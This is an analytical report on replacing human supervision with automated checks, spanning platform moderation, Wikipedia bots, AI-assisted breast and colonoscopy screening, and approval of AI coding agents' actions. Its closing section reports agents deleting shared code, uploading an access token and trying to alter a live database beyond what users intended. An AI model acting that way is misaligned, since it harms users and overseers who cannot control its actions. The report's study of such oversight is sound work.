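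Reviewers catch harmful content that the software misses, and every quarter they clear millions of YouTube videos that it wrongly flagged. Their decisions also train the software, so a company that cuts reviewers loses some of the data it would have used to improve its guardrail.

Platforms often publish a "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. The rate leaves out harmful posts that everybody missed. If software finds 95 harmful posts and users report five, the rate is 95 percent whether ten others or 10,000 stay up. A post can also count as proactively found after thousands of people have seen it, as long as none of them reported it. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company counts posts it found before users reported them. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, however, reports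 that Meta caught 97 percent of the violent posts it removed in one quarter of 2025 "before reaching users".

Prevalence, the share of views that are of posts breaking a given rule, is a better measure of harm. Meta estimates it from a sample of views. Its first published estimate for hate speech was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*).

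### Self-harm and child exploitation in 2020

In March 2020 Facebook sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. The pandemic caused this drop in supervision, so it isn't a case of software displacing reviewers, but it does show how the software performed with fewer of them. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, wrote that because the company had fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer self-harm posts on Facebook and Instagram, and on fewer posts involving child nudity and exploitation on Instagram. The table combines figures from Rosen's two reports with those in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

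| Posts acted on, 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.48 million | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Removals can drop because the company caught a smaller share of harmful posts or because users posted fewer of them. The first explanation is much more likely for Instagram's drop in self-harm removals. For the share caught to have stayed the same, users would have had to cut their posts about self-harm by about four fifths in the spring and resume them in the summer, just as reviewers were returning. If users posted as much about self-harm as before, the share Instagram caught fell by 79 percent, and if lockdown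 led them to post a fifth more, it fell by 82 percent.

Two other factors may exaggerate the pattern for self-harm. Meta later found that it had counted some of Instagram's self-harm posts from that spring as violent content, so some of the missing removals had been recorded in that category. In the summer the company also widened its policy to cover more kinds of graphic self-harm, which would have raised removals even without extra reviewers. Meta lists no similar correction to the number of child-exploitation posts it acted on, so the fall of about half in that category is more reliable evidence.

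The number of self-harm posts Facebook reported acting on also fell, from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second, but the loss of human reviewers may not fully explain the drop. The number had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) points out. Reviewers were at home for only part of March. Even if Facebook had removed nothing in the second half of that month, the first-quarter total would have fallen by about a sixth, but it fell by two thirds. Something else must have caused most of that earlier fall, and it may have continued into the spring.

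Facebook acted on more child-exploitation posts in the spring than before, while Instagram acted on half as many. This may be partly because one human decision can remove many posts, since software can find identical and near-identical copies of an image once a reviewer has judged it. If no one reviews a new image that has 20 copies, all 21 posts can stay online, but software can still find copies of images that reviewers judged years ago. Facebook's software was also further ahead, at least on hate speech. Of the hate speech each platform removed at the start of 2020, software found 89 percent on Facebook and 45 percent on Instagram before anyone reported it.

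Hate-speech removals on Facebook more than doubled while reviewers were away, because the company had extended its automated tools to more languages. Some of the 13 million extra removals may have been mistakes, but Facebook often couldn't offer appeals that spring, so the usual evidence of mistakes was missing.

It is also unclear how much harm the missed posts did. Rosen wrote that the company gave priority to the most harmful content, so the posts it missed were probably milder on average. Facebook estimated that self-harm content made up less than 0.05 percent of views, but prevalence could have quadrupled from one view in 10,000 to four and still been below that limit. The company had no estimate for violent content or adult nudity because, with fewer reviewers, it had put removing posts ahead of measuring how often people saw them.

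### YouTube's wider net

YouTube let its software remove many of the videos its reviewers could no longer check, knowing that some would be harmless. Leaving those videos up would have kept its removals accurate but let more harmful videos through. TheWrap reported the results in *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| YouTube, 2020 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun |
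|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Owners appealed about 3 percent of removals in both quarters, so the number of appeals doubled only because removals did. A larger share of appeals succeeded in the second quarter, when YouTube reinstated about 14 of every 1,000 videos it removed, up from about seven in the first.

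The real number of mistakes was higher, since most owners never appealed. They had less reason to appeal because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for videos removed without human review. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, YouTube would have wrongly removed 5.7 million videos. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

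YouTube's broader removals probably caught more harmful videos. Even if half of the second quarter's removals were wrong and none of the first quarter's were, YouTube would still have removed slightly more videos that broke its rules in the second quarter (5.7 million) than in the first (5.6 million). It removed 921,000 videos for violent extremism, up from about 260,000. It had deliberately accepted lower accuracy for extremism and child safety, so it also took down innocent videos of dares and challenges.

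In September YouTube began to bring more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter (2020). *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes a Financial Times article that described the software as an overzealous censor, especially of borderline videos. YouTube could change course after six months because it still had reviewers to bring back, whereas a company that had ended its reviewers' contracts would have to recruit and train new ones.

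The break-even formula leaves out wrongful removals, as it does the false gun alarm in Baltimore County, so a filter that removed every video would score as perfect. Facebook missed self-harm posts and YouTube wrongly removed videos because each had too few reviewers, and a fair test of moderation has to count both kinds of error.

### Wikipedia without its bot

ClueBot NG is a program that looks for vandalism in new edits to the English-language Wikipedia and undoes it within moments. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages to study how the rest of Wikipedia's quality control worked without it.

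While ClueBot NG was down, the typical time before somebody undid a bad edit almost doubled. A smaller share of edits was undone at first, but other editors and tools eventually undid about the same share as when the bot was running. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013) adds that bots made the vast majority of their corrections within a minute and that no other tool could make these early corrections during the outages.

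These results are evidence against the strongest fear about displacement, that people who rely on a guardrail will be unable to cope without it. Wikipedia's volunteers were evidently still able and willing to find vandalism. But the delay matters, because readers see the vandalism in the meantime. On an article with ten readers a minute, a false claim reaches about ten people if it lasts one minute and about 300 if it lasts half an hour. Counting only whether someone eventually fixed it would miss this difference.

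The study can't show whether volunteers patrolled less after the bot arrived, because it compares periods with and without the bot after people had already adapted to it. Volunteers may also make an extra effort for a week or two that they couldn't keep up for a year. And Wikipedia is unusually easy to repair, because it keeps every version of an article and almost any reader who spots vandalism can undo it. An Instagram user who sees a post encouraging self-harm can only report it and wait, and the wait may be long if the company has cut its reviewers.

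Wikipedia's editors also supervise the bots. An administrator can stop ClueBot NG by changing one page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which automatically undid any edit that scored above a chosen threshold on ORES, a machine-learning service that estimates whether an edit does damage. By 2018 it had been replaced by SeroBOT, which used a higher threshold (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019, *ORES*). A higher threshold leaves more vandalism for people to find but undoes fewer good edits. YouTube made the same trade-off in 2020, but Wikipedia's volunteers could choose the threshold themselves.

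### Half of the review requests

Unlike the temporary shortage of reviewers in 2020, the current cuts are meant to last. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported on 19 March that Meta would soon cut back its use of outside moderators hired through companies such as Accenture. According to Social Media Today, Meta said it would introduce the new AI systems over several years, and only "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods". People would still handle high-level decisions, including appeals and reports to the police.

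In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of Meta's human review requests and would handle more than nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), insiders said the change was mainly meant to help pay for Meta's investments in AI and could save billions of dollars. Meta denied that this was its motive.

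This is clearly displacement, but its size is harder to establish. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the 90 percent as a share of staff, but it is a share of review requests, and only for certain content. Requests also take different amounts of time. If the software takes over the easier half, which reviewers decide in 30 seconds each, and leaves them the half that takes two minutes each, the number of human reviews falls by 50 percent but the hours fall by only 20 percent.

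RMIT reports that more than 1,000 jobs in Dublin are at risk from Meta's cuts, 720 of them at a contractor that does content moderation and AI training. Those 720 jobs are not all in moderation, and the count doesn't show how many moderators will remain.

TikTok is making similar cuts. In February 2025 it laid off dozens of moderators from a trust and safety team of 40,000, according to the OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025). Later that year its moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace their team, and the company put several hundred British jobs at risk. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts in Singapore.

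Three hundred jobs would be less than 1 percent of a team of 40,000, though local cuts can matter more than their size if the people who leave are the ones who know a language or a country's politics. TikTok also referred to "business partnerships" when it announced the Dublin plan, which may mean moving some of the work to contractors. If contractors review the same posts for less money, the amount of human supervision hasn't fallen, although its quality may change.

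### How the models compare with people

Meta argues that its new systems moderate better than people do. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and cut error rates by more than 60 percent, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. By June, the average gains reported from internal tests were much smaller, with the systems making 13 percent fewer errors than people and finding 10 percent more violations. The earlier figures covered a single category, and Meta may have chosen one where the software did especially well.

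The averages are still a good result for Meta. With a model that finds more violations and makes fewer errors, Meta would avoid the choice YouTube faced in 2020. The model can also check posts faster than people can, which matters for the same reason it does on Wikipedia. If the tests are accurate and represent ordinary posts, replacing reviewers on those tasks should reduce both kinds of mistake.

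But testing software against people doesn't show how many harmful posts the two would catch together. Suppose 1,000 posts break a rule, people find 700 of them, and the model finds 770. If the model's 770 include all 700 that people found, human review adds nothing. If the model finds only 560 of those 700, plus 210 others, the two together find 910. Cutting the reviewers then lets through 140 harmful posts that they would have caught, even though the model finds more than they do. Meta would have to weigh those 140 against the cost of paying people to review everything.

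Meta had reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation but told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark, and it is unclear which model the reported averages describe. Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that the company had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected these criticisms.

A model's mistakes can also be more alike than people's. If one reviewer misunderstands a slang word, colleagues may still judge it correctly, but a model that misunderstands it may remove every post containing it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on difficult moderation cases, has raised this concern about errors that affect millions of decisions, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor classes Meta's change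 as a hazard, meaning harm is plausible but not documented.

The training data creates a longer-term problem. Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If people continue to decide appeals, they will produce new examples, but only of removed posts whose owners cared enough to appeal, not of harmful posts that the model left up. Meta could get those examples by having people review a random sample of posts, which would take far fewer reviewers than checking every flag.

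### Error rates and prevalence

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) has figures for late 2025, before the largest cuts. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. For 200 billion pieces, that would allow almost 200 million mistakes. The estimate is also a share of everything users posted, most of which was clearly acceptable, and not a share of what Meta removed. If Meta removed 1 percent of all content, including 0.1 percent of all content by mistake, one removal in ten would be wrong.

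For a brief period at the end of 2025, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals. Meta doesn't attribute the bug to its new AI systems, but the episode shows how one fault in an automated process can cause many errors at once.

The prevalence figures offer some support for Meta's position. On Facebook, violent and graphic content fell from about 0.19 percent of views to about 0.15 percent in one quarter, which Meta credits to an adjustment to its detection software. If Meta is right, the adjustment cut this content's share of views by about a fifth. Meta mentions no increase in human review.

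On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity appeared to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes this to better reviewer training and workflow changes that affected how reviewers labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more nudity than before. Because the figure depends on the people who judge the samples, replacing them could also change it.

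Meta has begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, and its next reports will include the results. If the software that measures prevalence has the same blind spots as the software that removes posts, a kind of abuse that neither detects could spread while the official figure stayed flat. The change also coincides with the switch to AI moderation, so it will be hard to compare prevalence before and after the switch. Meta could solve much of this by having people label a random sample alongside the AI for a few quarters and publishing both estimates.

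Rule changes complicate the comparison further. In an integrity report dated the same day as the announcement about moderators, Meta said it would redefine one category of violent groups, and would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa when they also contained signs of a threat. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, however, reported in March that Meta's existing rules weren't due to change. Removals in that area could fall because Meta allows more posts, even if the software catches every post that breaks the rules.

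Meta had also decided in January 2025 to cut back its use of outside fact-checkers, which was a choice about what to police. If users have seen more false claims since then, the new moderation software isn't necessarily the cause, and going back to human moderators wouldn't by itself restore the fact-checks.

The EU's Digital Services Act may allow a better test. It requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with indicators of how often their automated tools are wrong. If a company cut its moderators for one language much more than for others while using the same software and rules everywhere, researchers could compare how errors changed in each language. They would still need an independent measure of the harmful posts that stayed up, because a platform's own error rate may cover only posts it acted on.

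### Moderators' trauma

Software that takes over this work also protects the people who used to do it. RMIT reports that moderators have had to watch beheadings, cannibalism and the sexual abuse of children. A moderator may have to watch a disturbing video to the end to decide exactly where it breaks the rules. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators had diagnoses of severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another, some became addicted to graphic content or moved towards extreme views after reading so much misinformation and hate speech.

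In a 2020 American legal settlement, Meta agreed to provide counselling for its moderators. It also lets them blur images and remove the colour, though a recent Australian study questioned how well this works. Not having to look at the images at all would protect moderators much better, so replacing human review could reduce total harm even if users were no safer. Meta considers "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks best suited to AI, and moderators should also benefit most from automating these reviews.

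However, some of the exposure moves to other workers, who label disturbing material to train AI models. In 2023 Time reported that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling some of the most extreme content for an earlier model behind ChatGPT. One AI trainer for Meta described spending days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile to test a model's safeguards. Total exposure should still fall if one labelled example lets software judge thousands of similar posts, but the labellers may have less support than the moderators they replace.

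The remaining moderators may find their work harder in other ways. If software removes the obvious cases and sends them mostly harmless posts, they may miss more of the harmful ones, as baggage screeners do when weapons are rare. If it sends them only the most serious cases, they will see fewer disturbing posts but have little relief between them. RMIT argues that companies should support these moderators better, perhaps by employing them directly instead of through contractors.

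### Reviewing features before launch

Meta has also planned to automate its reviews of proposed product changes. Until recently, employees assessed nearly every update for risks to privacy and society, and a team needed their approval to release it. According to internal documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR and described in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025), software could take over up to 90 percent of these assessments.

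Meta told Burleigh that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that experts would still assess new or complex issues. NPR's documents suggest a broader plan that included AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Both accounts could be accurate if Meta considers many changes in those areas, such as a new colour for a reporting button, low-risk. Safety would then depend largely on how reliably Meta identifies the risky changes. Suppose it sends 900 of 1,000 changes a year to the software as low-risk. If 1 percent of those are dangerous, nine go through without an expert's assessment unless the software refers them back.

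A mistake at this stage can do far more damage than a mistake about a single post. A feature that makes it easier for strangers to contact children could produce thousands of harmful messages, which the moderation system would then have to find one by one. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that the reviews could be more efficient, but that if the company automated too much, "the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer".

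In July 2026 Meta released a feature that let people create and alter images of any adult with a public Facebook or Instagram account by tagging their username. Users objected immediately, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days, admitting it had "missed the mark". It is unclear from RMIT's account whether people or software had assessed the feature, so the case isn't evidence that automation caused the mistake. Still, the public had to catch the kind of risk that a reviewer should catch before launch.

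## Breast screening with fewer human readings

Meta compared its moderation models with human reviewers in internal tests. Swedish breast screening also cut human effort on purpose, but in a randomised trial that counted the cancers missed under each system. Nobody has run a comparable trial of the cameras on psychiatric wards.

European guidelines call for double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram, or breast X-ray, according to Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. Two readers find more small cancers than one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that a further review settles disagreements between readers in Britain's programme, and that the country is short of clinical radiologists by 30 percent. The work is repetitive,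 and screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers are therefore even rarer than the tools that people missed 30 percent of the time in Wolfe's search experiment.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara highlighted suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90 percent of these mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but the program never cleared a woman by itself.

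The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The last row shows their published rates converted into numbers of women.

| | With AI | Double reading |
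|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Interval cancers are the better test of net safety. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They include tumours that readers overlooked and tumours that grew afterwards. Doctors usually find them without the software's help, so the count includes cancers that the software tends to miss.

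The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20 percent. The results rule out a rise of more than about 18 percent, or three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women, and are compatible with a fall of about a third. Large interval cancers were less common with AI (38 against 48), which is reassuring, though that difference wasn't tested statistically.

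The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards in that group. Double reading would probably have found many of the remaining 65 at the next round. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case treating them was unnecessary. The number of lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis.

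The trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women at their next screening. Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, told The ASCO Post that studies of future screening rounds would help establish the long-term benefits and risks (*Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*).

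MASAI is still the strongest evidence in any of these cases that an institution can greatly reduce supervision without making people less safe. Non-randomised comparisons from ordinary practice also support this. Germany's programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and Denmark's rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after it introduced AI.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

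People had similar hopes for computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for mammograms in 1998. CAD spread quickly on tentative evidence, partly because Medicare and private insurers paid for it, according to MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women screened at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. According to NEJM Clinician, their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent. False alarms therefore rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that cancer detection also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Women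 had more biopsies, but the researchers couldn't clearly link these to better detection of invasive cancer.

The old software was much less selective. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it marked an average of 2.8 places per case and put at least one mark on 82 percent of the cases without cancer. Earlier readers had missed all the cancers in the study. With the software's help, 19 radiologists found 42 percent of them instead of 32, but they also recalled 24 percent of the healthy cases instead of 17. Marks were so common on healthy scans that any one mark gave a radiologist little reason to worry. Transpara's top score is more informative. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave that score to 87 percent of the cancers that screening had detected.

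CAD gave American radiologists more places to check. Transpara did too, but it also directed the second reader to the scans where another look was most likely to help. Fenton's study is therefore evidence that a guardrail can do harm through false alarms, not that it displaced supervision. However, researchers had already tried using CAD to replace the second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial that randomised 31,057 women to test whether one reader with CAD could match two, and Azavedo and colleagues were still reviewing the question in 2012.

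Some of the contrast may come from how researchers measured the results. Fenton compared seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD, so other changes there could have contributed. American radiologists also started with far more false alarms, 98 per 1,000 healthy women compared with about 15 in Sweden. MASAI doesn't show that Transpara would have worked as well in American clinics.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

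MASAI measured how well the software and readers performed together, and didn't test whether radiologists looked less carefully at scans with a low score. Incentive models predict that they would, since a careful search is less likely to find cancer when the score is low.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

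| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm of having the advice if correct suggestions raised the scores in the first column. If inexperienced radiologists would classify 70 percent of cases correctly by themselves, then on these figures the advice would help them overall as long as it was wrong less than about 16 percent of the time. In the experiment it was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases. But people might follow a more accurate system even more readily, which would make its rare errors harder to catch.

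Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions could help. The article also suggests showing them how confident the system is. Human advice can cause the same problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This is a good reason for the two radiologists in double reading to work independently.

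A study from July 2026 comes closer to testing the danger in MASAI that a radiologist might overlook a cancer because the AI hasn't flagged it. Ten readers from Britain's screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less closely with AI. This is direct evidence of displaced attention, because the same people read the same cases both ways. But the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

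AI can still leave patients better off despite such a large drop. Suppose it misses ten cancers in 100. Readers would find about seven of the ten by themselves but four with the AI on, so they miss three more because they rely on it. If its marks help them find at least four more of the other 90, they find more cancers overall. In another eye-tracking study, of 12 radiologists, AI improved accuracy and drew more attention to suspicious areas, according to RSNA (2025). In MASAI, any cancers that single readers missed because of a low score would tend to appear later as interval cancers. The trial found no increase in these, so the software's benefits seem to have at least offset any lost attention.

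### Colonoscopy without the AI

These experiments test people while the AI is giving advice, but deskilling is a loss of the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence of deskilling is a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible growths on the live video. In the study, doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths (adenomas) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

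For that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 highly experienced doctors performed 795 of these procedures before and 648 after. So large a fall in detection would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.009), and the link with AI remained after adjusting for other factors.

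A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and an obvious one is workload, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors may have found adenomas less often. The patients may also have differed. Doctors used AI in 734 of the later procedures, and if they chose it for people more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer.

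Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was possible. Doctors who are used to waiting for the software's marks might search less actively when it is off. If so, a reminder might correct this complacency faster than retraining would. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable explanation, that doctors shift their effort to things like exposing more of the bowel wall. This does no harm while the software works, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor finds fewer adenomas without the software.

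If the drop was real, whether patients were worse off overall depends on how often doctors used the AI. The Polish centres used it in 53 percent of procedures. If the AI raises detection nine percentage points above the doctors' original rate, roughly the gain in one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors would have to use it in about 40 percent of procedures to make up for the extra adenomas they miss in the rest. If the gain is only three points, they would have to use it in about two thirds.

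Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to van de Sande and other critics, called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. They also pointed out that deskilling could distort trials of AI. If doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working unaided, the AI will look more useful than it is.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

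| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The result weakens the case for lasting deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six in Poland. They found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to tell much about them individually.

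The Polish study also tested doctors without AI while they were still using it with other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit Osmani's idea about habits. A hospital that has AI in only some of its rooms would still have reason to worry, because its doctors would keep switching between working with AI and without it.

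AI might even build skill in people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so it can't separate the effect of the training from differences in their ability.

### How long a trial would need

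The MASAI trial recruited women for 20 months and then followed them for interval cancers, which was long enough to detect a large immediate harm. It wasn't designed to detect deskilling, because it compared two groups of women and didn't test the same radiologists without AI over the years.

Even a trial of that size would struggle to do so. Double reading caught 262 of about 355 cancers, or 74 percent. Suppose researchers repeated the measurement a few years later on the same number of women, and unaided readers caught only 69 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

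The trial may also have protected radiologists' skills. If the same people read for both groups, they kept practising without AI on half the women, and that practice would end once a programme used AI for everyone. The radiologists had presumably learned to read mammograms before they began using Transpara. The risk may be greater for people who start their careers with it, and a trial would have to follow them for a decade or more to measure it.

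Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models how much practice people need to keep their skills. With the numbers Bauer chose for radiology, where the AI fails on 10 percent of cases, people must work through 92 percent of cases properly rather than just approve them. The required share rises as the AI improves, because the model assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Radiologists also learn from biopsy results and from the cancers they find, so the model probably overestimates how much practice they need, but it identifies a real problem with an AI that is almost always right.

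Test cases would reveal deskilling sooner than waiting for cancers to appear. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. A screening programme could hide the AI's score and marks from the first reader on one scan in 20, then have a second reader use the AI as usual. That would add about 4 percent to the number of readings in MASAI. Among 53,000 women, those scans would contain only about 17 of the cancers that screening finds, so the programme would also need to mix in old scans with known cancers.

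### When the software stops or changes

When its software fails, a screening programme needs enough radiologists as well as skilled ones. Returning to double reading would have required 79 percent more readings in MASAI's AI group. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload couldn't provide them, even if the remaining radiologists were as skilled as before. It could postpone appointments for a week or two with little harm, but during a long outage, perhaps after a cyberattack, it would have to choose between delays and single reading without AI.

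Failures that nobody notices could do more damage. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not easily work out how often the program was wrong. A fault that gave cancers low scores in breast screening would be just as hard for a radiologist to spot. Each affected woman would lose her second reader, and the first might look less carefully. The resulting interval cancers could take up to two years to appear.

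A routine software update changes which women's mammograms get a second reader. The newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent for the version used in MASAI. That update was an improvement, but the next might not be. Before using a new version, programmes could test it on a fixed set of old mammograms with known cancers. They could also track the share of women who get the top score each week, since a sudden change would be visible long before any interval cancers were.

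## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents increasingly let software approve actions without anyone looking at them, much as Meta plans to do with product changes it considers low-risk. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. The user sets a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program, and the agent works out the steps. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, have both published detailed data on how people supervise agents that write software.

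### Permission prompts and automatic checks

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes agents have made inside the company. Agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent took more initiative than the user had intended.

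Codex asks for approval less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit one folder and run local commands. It needs permission only for actions outside those limits, such as using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. A user who spent a minute on each request would need 12 hours.

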